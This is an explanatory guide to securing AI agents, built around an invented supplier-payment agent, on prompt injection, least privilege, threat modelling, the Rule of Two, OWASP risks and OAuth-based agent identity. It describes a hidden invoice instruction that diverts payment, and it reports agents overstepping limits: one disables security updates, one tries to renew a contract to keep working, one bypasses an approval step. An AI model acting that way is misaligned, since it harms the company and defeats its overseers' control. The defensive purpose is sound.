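# Security controls for AI agents that act in digital systems

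## What an AI agent is and how it can cause harm

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps towards a goal. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Granados (2026) points out in a post for the Agentic AI Foundation that, without tools, the model suggests the steps and the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. An agent does these things through connected programs. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools, and notes that such systems can run with little or no human oversight.

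That connection creates the security problem. A clerk who receives a misleading email may notice the deception before acting on it. If an agent reads the mailbox and also holds the login for the payment system, the same email can lead to a bank transfer that no person has reviewed.

Take an invented company whose agent pays its suppliers. (Every name and amount in this example is illustrative.) Invoices arrive by email. The agent reads them, looks up the supplier, checks the sums against a spreadsheet, orders the payment and writes back. Staff in the accounts team can also type requests to it. It has five tools:

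| Tool | What it does | What the agent's login opens |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Fetches messages and attachments | The accounts mailbox, to which anyone can write |
| `lookup_supplier` | Returns a supplier's contact details and bank account | The supplier database, read-only |
| `run_code` | Runs short programs on spreadsheets | The finance department's whole shared drive |
| `create_payment` | Orders a bank transfer | The company's payment account |
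| `send_reply` | Answers the sender | Outgoing mail |

The shared drive also holds the payroll files. The agent can read them only because giving it access to the whole drive was the quickest way to set it up.

### The agent loop

The model's own part in this is smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company behind the Claude models states the rule flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. Ordinary software, usually known as the harness, then executes the call. For the invoice agent the cycle goes like this:

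1. The harness builds the model's input from the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task ("process the new invoices").
2. The model returns a tool call, say `read_mail` with the argument `unread`.
3. The harness runs the tool and gets back a result, in this case the text of an email and its attached invoice.
4. The harness adds that text to the end of the input and sends the whole thing to the model again.
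5. The model, whose input now includes the invoice, returns another tool call, perhaps `lookup_supplier`. The harness repeats from step 3 until the model returns an ordinary message ("Paid £4,200 to Northgate Paper") instead of a tool call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, with a detail that matters for security: the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. A sentence from an email that the agent read at nine o'clock is therefore still in the input when the model proposes a payment twenty tool calls later. (Codex does replace the history with a shorter version once it passes a size limit. An attacker's sentence may or may not survive that.)

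Some tools come with the harness, and others come from outside it, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends a `tools/list` request to a separate server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. To use a tool, the harness sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, and the server returns the result. The invoice agent's supplier database, for example, could sit behind an MCP server run by the firm that sells the database. The protocol's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. This isn't a count of users, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly,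 but MCP is clearly widely used.

MCP specifies the format of the request and the reply, but it doesn't make either trustworthy. Whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions, which become part of the model's input.

### One stream of text

Ordinary programs keep their instructions apart from the data they process. Where that separation fails, attackers get in, and the best-known case is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a programmer builds the supplier lookup by gluing whatever the visitor types into the middle of a command:

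`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '` + typed name + `'`

A visitor who searches for `Northgate Paper` gets one supplier, but typing `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every supplier. Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer sends `SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the structure of that command before it replaces the question mark with the typed name. A stray quotation mark can then no longer become part of the command, and the database searches for a supplier whose name is exactly what the visitor typed.

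A harness also joins instructions and data, and it has no parameterised alternative that would keep them separate. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where the model $F$ receives the prompt $p$ and the data $d$ as one string. Whoever writes $d$ can therefore include instructions in it. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

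A December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where somebody else's model will later retrieve it. They tested the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and classified the possible damage, from data theft to worms that spread through email assistants. The products they attacked are now old, but the same mechanism threatens the invoice agent.

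Developers have tried to build the missing boundary into the model. The harness labels each piece of text with a role, and training teaches the model to give some roles more weight than others. Bolin lists these roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal representation of a role matches the label. They trained small classifiers on the model's activations, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then gave the model text whose style conflicted with its label, the classifiers identified text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. Labels are therefore a useful hint to the model, but an attacker can get around them by imitating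 the style of a more trusted role.

A more general argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers. They ask how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

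$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sets of representations never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible guesser still errs 1% of the time. At the entrance to the model some overlap is certain, because the word "pay" becomes the same list of numbers whether the company wrote it or a thief did. Deeper in, where the surrounding text has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and don't prove it, so the measurements by Ye and colleagues are probably the better evidence there. The theorem also only rules out a guarantee. It puts no floor under how rare failures could become in practice.

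Another, simpler obstacle is that the company wants the invoice to influence the agent. Honest and fraudulent invoices both contain requests like "Please pay £4,200 to the account below." Unlike a database, which can store a supplier's name without interpreting it, a model has to interpret the invoice to do its job.

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison leads web developers to expect the same kind of fix. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) puts both in the same family as buffer overflows, but its practical conclusion is close to his. It concludes that the separation between instructions and data has to come from outside the model.

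### Three sources of harm

An agent can lose money even when no one attacks it, though prompt injection gets most of the attention. Sorting harms by who intended them, if anyone did, helps because a defence against one kind can be useless against another.

An AI agent can cause harm by malfunctioning. For example, the model calls `create_payment` to pay Northgate Paper £4,200. The bank makes the transfer, but its confirmation arrives too late and the payment tool reports a failure. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the harness should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Retrying is sensible when the error is a mistyped date, but here it pays Northgate Paper twice, for a total of £8,400. Malfunction also includes reaching a goal by a bad shortcut. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with American, British, Canadian and New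 Zealand agencies, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with maximising uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

Harm can also come from an outside attacker. Suppose an attacker emails the company an invoice that contains a line of white text on a white background. In that line, the attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells the agent to leave the change out of its reply. A clerk would not see this text, but the mail tool extracts it with the rest of the invoice, and the harness adds it all to the model's input. The model now has two account numbers, one from the supplier database and one from the invoice, and it proposes a payment to the account on the invoice. The attacker needed only the company's email address and never logged in to any system.

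Authorized users can also misuse an agent. Suppose an employee in accounts types, "Open the salary file on the shared drive and tell me what my colleagues earn." The agent reads the file and answers because its login has access, even though the employee's does not. A filter that looks for injected instructions would correctly let this request through, since it came from a genuine user. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a more serious case, in which an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs.

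NIST categorizes the risks a little differently. Its notice concentrates on risks that come from machine-learning models, so it covers outside attacks, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that misbehave without any tampering, but it doesn't list the dishonest insider. That would be a serious omission for someone securing a real agent, because the payroll request takes no technical skill.

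### Limiting the damage

The hidden text and the payroll request both exploit a weakness that security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker manipulates a program into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Engineers can fix this problem in ordinary programs, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so some risk always remains and the design has to limit what a confused agent can do. To judge the worst case, he imagines giving the attacker the agent's tools directly.

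The invoice agent does poorly by that measure. The obvious remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access the current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. If the agent's login opened only one folder of invoices instead of the whole drive, the payroll request would fail however the employee phrased it.

Other controls belong at trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The invoice agent has one where email enters the model's input and another where the model's tool calls go to the payment system. A check on incoming email would have to recognise hostile text, and no dependable test for that exists. Tool calls are easier to check because they consist of named fields, such as an amount and an account number, which ordinary software can compare with the company's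 records.

No single check covers everything, so defence in depth means layering independent controls so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) claims to prove that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. That result depends on the survey's own definition of the layers, which gives each a separate trust boundary. Even without that proof, the invoice agent shows why several controls are needed, since a narrower login wouldn't stop the double payment and a check for duplicate payments wouldn't protect the payroll.

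All of this depends on the difference between a control and an instruction. Suppose a company instructs its agent, "Never pay more than £5,000 without a manager's approval." The model receives that sentence as text, alongside the invoices. The instruction is useful because it makes large unapproved payments less likely, but the model may not follow it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. A control is software outside the model. For instance, a payment service can compare the amount with £5,000 and refuse any larger transfer, and nothing in an email can change the result of that comparison.

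Instructions to a model are easy to confuse with enforced controls, because harnesses often describe their controls to the model in words. Bolin explains that Codex adds a message to the model's input describing the sandbox, the restricted environment in which its shell commands run. The sandbox itself enforces the limits, and only for Codex's own shell tool. Tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. A requirement for human approval can also go unenforced. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but whether anyone can depends on the harness. A fair test of any safeguard is to suppose that the model does what the safeguard forbids, and then ask what would stop the action.

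A control can pass that test and still be insufficient. The £5,000 limit doesn't stop a £4,200 payment to a thief's account. To catch that payment, the system has to compare the account number with the supplier database. The control also has to get the facts it checks from a source the model can't write to. If the model fills in the `approved_by` field in `create_payment`, the company is again relying on the model to follow a request.

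## Mapping what an agent can reach and what could go wrong

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker, a dishonest user or a plain mistake could make a system do, and of what would stop it. For an agent, most of the work is careful listing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends an inventory of every agent, pilots included, and then tracing the path from untrusted text to any action with serious consequences. In practice that comes to six steps:

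1. List the agents in use, including any that staff set up on their own. Keren Katz of the security firm Tenable warns in a press release from OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes software security guidance, that companies often don't realise agents are running in their environments.
2. Give each agent an owner, a named person who answers for what it does and can switch it off.
3. Write down everything the agent reads and, next to each item, who can write to it.
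4. Write down the data and tools it can reach, going by what its login opens and not by what the job needs.
5. For each tool, write down the worst effect of a single call, and then what several tools could do in combination.
6. Trace every path from an input that an outsider can write to, through the model, to one of those effects. For each path, name the control outside the model that would stop it. If there is none, the path is open.

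Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Accounts mailbox | Anyone with an email address |
| Typed requests | Staff in the accounts team |
| Files on the shared drive | Everyone in finance, and anyone whose attachments they save there |
| Supplier database | The purchasing team, and the firm that runs the database server |
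| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs each tool's server |

Outsiders may have a way into both the shared drive and the supplier database, even though both look internal. If a clerk saves a supplier's spreadsheet to the drive, the supplier's text can reach the agent through `run_code` weeks later, with no email involved. The database matters even more, because the company would use it to catch a payment to the wrong account. If suppliers can update their own bank details through a web portal, a thief with one supplier's password can replace that supplier's bank details with his own, and payments to his account will pass the check.

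An attacker who emails the agent has at least three options. The email can tell the agent to call `create_payment` with a thief's account number. It can also tell the agent to fetch the payroll file with `run_code` and send it out with `send_reply`. Blocking outgoing mail wouldn't fully stop the leak, because a bank transfer usually carries a reference line that the payee can read, and the model could put a few salaries in each one.

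OpenAI offers three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another person or system must make an independent decision. The last is probably the most useful, because it gives an owner one concrete outcome to consider. For the invoice agent as it stands, that outcome is an empty payment account, since nothing limits the size or number of transfers.

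### Two quick tests

Tracing every path takes time, but two rules of thumb give a fast first answer. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed one of them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). If an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, an attacker can use instructions in that content to trick the agent into sending them the data. Willison counts almost anything as a channel for sending data, including a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks. His example of a tool that combines all three is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public issues that anyone can file, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

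The other is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Meta took the idea partly from Willison and partly from a 2019 rule for Chromium browser programmers. That rule, as Willison quotes it in *Chromium Docs* (2025), allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

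| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Exposure to untrusted content | A: can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | B: can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Action | Ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data | C: can change state or communicate externally |
| If all three hold | An attacker can easily steal the data | The agent may not run autonomously and needs supervision at a minimum |

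The trifecta and the Rule of Two can give different answers. Suppose the company removes the agent's access to the payroll files and everything else confidential, leaving only the mailbox and `create_payment`. The agent passes the trifecta test because it has no confidential data left to steal, but a hidden line in an invoice can still make it send £4,200 to a thief. The Rule of Two catches this risk because the payment account is a sensitive system and a payment changes state. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison writes that the trifecta covers only data theft and that Meta's Rule of Two fills that gap.

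Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent with untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) can do harm even where no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". The rule therefore works only if a company reads B broadly, because someone who takes it to mean only private data would approve an agent that can empty a bank account.

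One objection to both tests is that many useful agents need all three properties. Meta's opening example, an assistant that reads a person's inbox and answers messages, has all of them. Willison still advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to filter out 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. Meta is more permissive and allows an agent with all three properties to run if a person approves its actions or if there is "another reliable means of validation". An agent can also change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

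Meta's answer is more practical, but it relies heavily on the human approver. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that background jobs will be hard to fit into the rule because human approval is disruptive or ineffective there.

The invoice agent has all three properties, and C is the one the company can remove. The agent can prepare payments while something other than the model decides whether to release them. Accepting email only from known suppliers would not reliably remove A, because a thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can write from the right address. Without B, the agent can't pay anyone.

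### Risks that don't start with hostile text

Neither test would flag a payment that goes out twice or an employee who asks for the payroll file. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats its rule doesn't address, so a broader list of threats helps.

The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), sorts the risks into five categories. (The agencies belong to the five countries of the intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes.)

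Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity.

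Design and configuration risks are mistakes in how the system is set up, such as checking a permission only at startup. Behaviour risks arise when a model pursues its goal in an unwanted way, misrepresents what it did, or follows an attacker's instructions. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. For example, one agent may invent a fact that the next accepts, or a planning fault may make agents pass a task back and forth until they use up the system's resources. Accountability risks appear after something goes wrong. For example, several agents may have contributed to a wrong payment, and the logs may be too fragmented to show which one caused it.

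The categories overlap quite a bit, so they work better as prompts for questions than as a way to sort incidents. The procurement case, which is close to the invoice agent, involves excessive access, a compromised component and misleading logs. Path-tracing would be least likely to reveal accountability problems, because the problem there is that nobody can later establish what the agent did, not any action it took.

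The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also tell organisations to consider alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, July 2026), repeats this advice.

The agencies probably intend low-risk work as the default, and the heavier controls for organisations that go further anyway. Taken literally, their guidance rules out an agent that pays suppliers, but it also recommends human approval before high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents only did low-risk work. OpenAI, which sells agents, uses invoice processing as an example of work an agent can do within limits. The agencies have no product to sell, and their question about alternatives is a good one for this company. If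 most suppliers send the same form every month, conventional software with fixed rules can pay them and stop when an invoice doesn't fit. The agent is then worth its risk only for the invoices that the software can't handle.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which came out in December 2025, is more useful as a checklist. According to OWASP, more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and vendors contributed to it. The list names ten risks, from ASI01 to ASI10. Grouping them by the control that does most to answer each one makes it easier to see what is missing:

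| Control | OWASP entries | Question for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Can an email change which account gets the money? |
| A distinct identity with narrow permissions | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | What else does the login open, and could another program pose as the agent? |
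| Checking each action before it runs | ASI02 Tool Misuse; ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Does the approver see the company's records, or only the agent's explanation? |
| Isolating code | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | What can a program started by `run_code` read, and where can it connect? |
| Vetting tools and stored memory | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Who can change a tool, or what the agent remembers between tasks? |
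| Monitoring, with a way to stop the agent | ASI08 Cascading Failures; ASI10 Rogue Agents | Who would notice forty payments in an hour? |

Most of the names are self-explanatory. ASI09 refers to an agent's polished, confident explanations that lead a person to approve something harmful, so the approver needs facts from a source other than the agent. ASI07 refers to forged messages between agents, so it matters little to the invoice company until the company adds a second agent.

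Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the risks are not theoretical, and they name a real case for six of the ten. Under ASI01, for example, they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts were used to steal data through an AI assistant. They name no case for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, so the post gives less evidence for those four. These risks can still be important, and the payroll request is a plain instance of excessive privilege.

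The list also has a gap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 as the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs. The double payment after the bank's late confirmation had none of these causes, so a company that worked through all ten entries could still pay Northgate Paper twice.

### Who is responsible for which control

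Several organisations are usually involved in building and running an agent, and each may assume another has dealt with a given risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of companies that build the most advanced models. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work roughly as follows.

Model developers should anticipate how others will use their models, assess the general risks and keep improving the models' resistance to prompt injection. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent into service, have the controls that don't depend on the model's judgement: sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. The brief defines tool and harness providers but doesn't list their duties. It does point out that every action passes through the harness, which makes it a natural place to check and log actions, and that some developers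 route outside tools through directories of vetted ones. Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke. The brief also mentions third parties such as merchants, whose sites may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

Model developers fund and run the Forum, so it isn't surprising that it gives deployers the heaviest practical duties. The division still makes sense, because only the deployer knows, for example, that `create_payment` should never exceed £5,000. The duties given to users are harder to defend. Willison, writing about a browser agent that left users to judge when it was safe to log in, calls such decisions an unfair burden on almost any user. An accounts clerk, for example, can't tell whether an invoice contains hidden text, so the company shouldn't design an agent that relies on her to notice it.

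Contracts and hosting arrangements somewhat change who is responsible for what. OpenAI explains that a provider that operates the platform and harness often becomes responsible for isolating customers from one another. The customer still decides who may start the agent, what data it reaches and which actions need approval. If the company runs its own connector between a hosted agent and its payment system, it remains responsible for that connector. For the invoice agent, the company is the deployer, its accounts staff are the users, and the firm behind the supplier database is a tool provider. The owner should record who is responsible for each control and ask the outside firms for evidence that their controls exist.

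### Deciding what the invoice agent may do

The last step is to ask, for each action the agent could take, whether the company could undo it and how bad the result could be. All sums here are illustrative.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Plausible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices in the mailbox | Nothing to undo | Hostile text enters the model's input | Automate |
| Look up a supplier | Nothing to undo | Small | Automate |
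| Run calculations on invoice spreadsheets | Yes, from a backup | A wrong total | Restrict to one folder, with no network access |
| Read the rest of the shared drive | No, once the data has left | Every salary in the company leaks | Leave out |
| Pay a known supplier up to £5,000 | Sometimes, if the supplier returns it | £5,000 per payment | Restrict to payments that match the records, up to £20,000 a day |
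| Pay more than £5,000, or pay a new supplier | Rarely | The whole sum | Hold for approval |
| Send a fixed acknowledgement to the address on file | No | Small | Automate |
| Send a reply in the agent's own words | No | Confidential data leaves the company | Hold for approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | Every later payment to that supplier | Leave out |
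| Sign or renew a contract | Rarely | A legal commitment | Leave out |

Reading the shared drive shows why the two questions belong together. Reading changes nothing on the drive, so a reviewer who checked only for changes would approve it, even though the agent could leak a salary list and nobody could undo the leak.

The row on payments up to £5,000 is the most debatable. "Match the records" means that software outside the model finds the account number in the supplier database, a purchase order for the amount, and no earlier payment for the same invoice. The purchase order matters in a case OpenAI describes, where an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the limits, but nobody authorized the agent to take on a new contract. The records check blocks the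 renewal because there is no purchase order for it.

With these limits, the agent can pay out at most £20,000 a day, and only to real suppliers with outstanding orders, as long as the records are sound. Without them, it could pay the whole balance to anyone. The software check would arguably count as reliable validation under Meta's rule. A company that follows the Five Eyes advice strictly would instead hold every payment for approval. That is safer in theory, but 300 invoices a month would mean 300 nearly identical requests, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people passively click through can create the illusion of oversight. The approver is more likely to read the requests if the company holds only the large and unfamiliar payments.

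The table is valid only for the tools as they were when the owner filled it in. OpenAI points out that a read-only connector may gain a write action in its next update. If the database firm adds a tool for editing supplier records, the agent could then change bank details without anyone at the company changing the agent's setup. New actions should therefore stay switched off until the owner has reviewed them and added them to the table.

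## Giving the agent an identity and limiting its permissions

The table of permitted actions won't restrict the invoice agent until the company turns entries like "leave out" into permissions that other systems enforce. For now, the agent's login still opens the whole shared drive and the payment account. The company first has to decide whose login the agent uses.

Companies commonly take one of two shortcuts. They let the agent sign in as an employee, or they give it an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to a service in place of a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, objects to both. An agent with an employee's login can reach everything she can, and nobody can later separate its actions from hers. An API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who copies it can use it. If the invoice agent signs in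 as Priya, an invented accounts clerk, and pays a thief, the records show that Priya made the payment. If three agents share one key, the company can't tell which of them paid, and it can't cancel one agent's access without cancelling all three.

The better option is to give the agent its own account, with separate credentials and permissions and a named owner. Few people dispute this. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others as supporters of unique agent identities with narrow, quickly revocable permissions. Some of these companies sell identity products, but NIST, which does not, gives much the same advice.

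### Acting for a person or for the company

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user, and should be limited by that user's permissions, from agents started by a schedule, an event or another agent. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests choosing between them by whether the work belongs to the business as a whole or to one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers, so it runs only under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for one engineer. It still runs under its own identity, but each request also carries the engineer's identity, and the agent can do only what both identities are permitted to do.

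The invoice agent acts for the company when a new email starts it at night, and for Priya when she types requests during the day. The supplier who sent the email is never the user, even though the email contains a request and a name. If the company's software treated the sender as the user, an attacker could choose whose authority the agent uses by forging that person's address.

The night work is riskier in one respect, because no user's permissions limit the agent. The company could reasonably register two identities for the agent and give the one it uses at night less access.

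### How delegated access works

The usual standard for letting a program act for someone is OAuth. Anyone who has let an app see their calendar without giving it their password has probably used it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), report that MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents and follows the draft of version 2.1. Suppose Priya asks the agent to check Northgate Paper's latest invoice against the supplier database:

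1. Priya signs in to the company's authorisation server, the software that issues access tokens. It shows her what access the agent is requesting, and she consents.
2. The server issues a token, a signed piece of data that grants limited access for a short time.
3. The harness sends the token to the supplier database along with the tool call. The model doesn't need to see it.
4. The database checks the signature and the expiry time, and checks that the token names this database and covers this action. If any check fails, it refuses the call.
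5. The token expires. The company can also revoke it early, but a tool that checks only the signature won't learn of the revocation, which is a good reason to keep lifetimes short.

The token in step 2 might contain the following (all values are illustrative):

| Field | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Priya | Names the person whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | Invoice agent | Names the program making the call |
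| Audience | Supplier database | Tells every other service to refuse the token |
| Scope | Read supplier records | Rules out editing them |
| Expiry | Ten minutes | Limits how long a stolen copy works |

The check in step 4 has to happen on every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a support agent that kept relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. After an attacker compromised its scheduling component, the agent could still call account-management functions that should have required a check each time.

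Short lifetimes also fail if the agent holds a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. Thakker calls a refresh token stored beside the agent "a long-lived secret by another name". He recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it. NIST points to a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

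### Passing authority between services

Suppose the firm behind the supplier database wants its MCP server to fetch a credit rating from a third company. MCP's authorisation specification forbids the server from simply forwarding the token that the invoice agent sent. A server may accept only tokens issued for that server, and it needs a separate token for any other service it calls.

Without that rule, the audience field would be pointless. If several services accept the same token, a thief who steals it from the least secure one can use it at the others, and none of them can distinguish a call from the agent from a call by a server in between. The company can't see how an outside firm's server handles tokens internally, but it can test half of the rule by sending the server a valid token issued for a different service, which the server should refuse.

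The approved alternative is OAuth Token Exchange, in which a program presents its token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one for the next service. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains that this lets an agent act for a person while appearing as itself, with both identities on record. A related standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the program ask for one action on one resource instead of a broad permission such as "make payments". Both standards only carry permissions, so someone still has to decide what Priya and the agent should be allowed to do.

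### Combining three sets of permissions

An agent's effective permission should be the intersection of what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the current task requires:

$$E = U \cap A \cap T$$

Here $U$, $A$ and $T$ are the sets of actions open to the user, the agent and the task, and $E$ contains only the actions that appear in all three. Suppose Priya asks the agent to check the Northgate Paper invoice before the company has fixed the agent's access to the shared drive:

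- $U$ = {read invoices, look up suppliers, propose payments}
- $A$ = {read invoices, look up suppliers, propose payments, read payroll}
- $T$ = {read invoices, look up suppliers}
- $E$ = {read invoices, look up suppliers}

If Priya asks for her colleagues' salaries instead, $T$ becomes {read payroll}. That action is in $A$ but not in $U$, so $E$ is empty and the drive denies the request, however she words it. The request worked in the original set-up because the drive checked only $A$.

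The task set $T$ blocks access that the user and the agent both have but the task doesn't need. Suppose the payroll manager, who may read salaries, asks the agent to check an invoice that contains hidden instructions to fetch the salary file. $U$ and $A$ both include payroll, so only $T$ blocks the request. At night there is no user, so $E$ is just $A \cap T$. The company should therefore remove payroll from $A$ as well.

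$T$ is the hardest of the three to get right. If the model writes the list of required actions itself, hostile text in its input can add actions to the list. The list has to come from outside the model, either from a fixed template for each kind of job or from a person's confirmation. In Biometric Update's example of the second approach, an employee named Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The software takes her identity from her signed-in session, shows her exactly what it will submit, and records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The permission works only once and expires if unused. If the reply times out, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A payment service built the same way wouldn't have paid Northgate Paper twice.

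Limiting an agent's permissions matters even without an attacker. The article describes a test assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

The intersection determines which tools the agent may use, but not whether a particular payment is right. An agent allowed to make payments could still send £4,200 to a thief, so the system also needs rules on the arguments of each call. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has assembled from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. The intersection doesn't settle this either, because Priya could be entitled to see every source but not the combination.

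### Delegating to another agent

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that called it:

$$E_{\text{sub}} = E_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{sub}} \cap T_{\text{sub}}$$

For example, the invoice agent might ask a sub-agent to add up a supplier's spreadsheet. The sub-agent only needs to read that file. With no other permissions, it can't pay anyone or open the supplier database, even if the file contains hostile instructions. It can still return a false total or include the hostile text in its answer, so the invoice agent should treat that answer as untrusted content.

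An agent can get around its own limits by sending requests to a second agent with broader permissions. Suppose the company also runs a treasury agent that may pay anyone. If it accepts every request from the invoice agent, the invoice agent can effectively pay anyone too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can affect the agent that trusts it. The payment service should therefore check the authority that the work started with, as well as the identity of the last agent in the chain.

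Standards for narrowing an agent's authority at each delegation are unfinished. Token exchange can produce a narrower token at each step if the authorisation server is set up to do so. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the original authority along a chain of agents and reduce it with each delegation.

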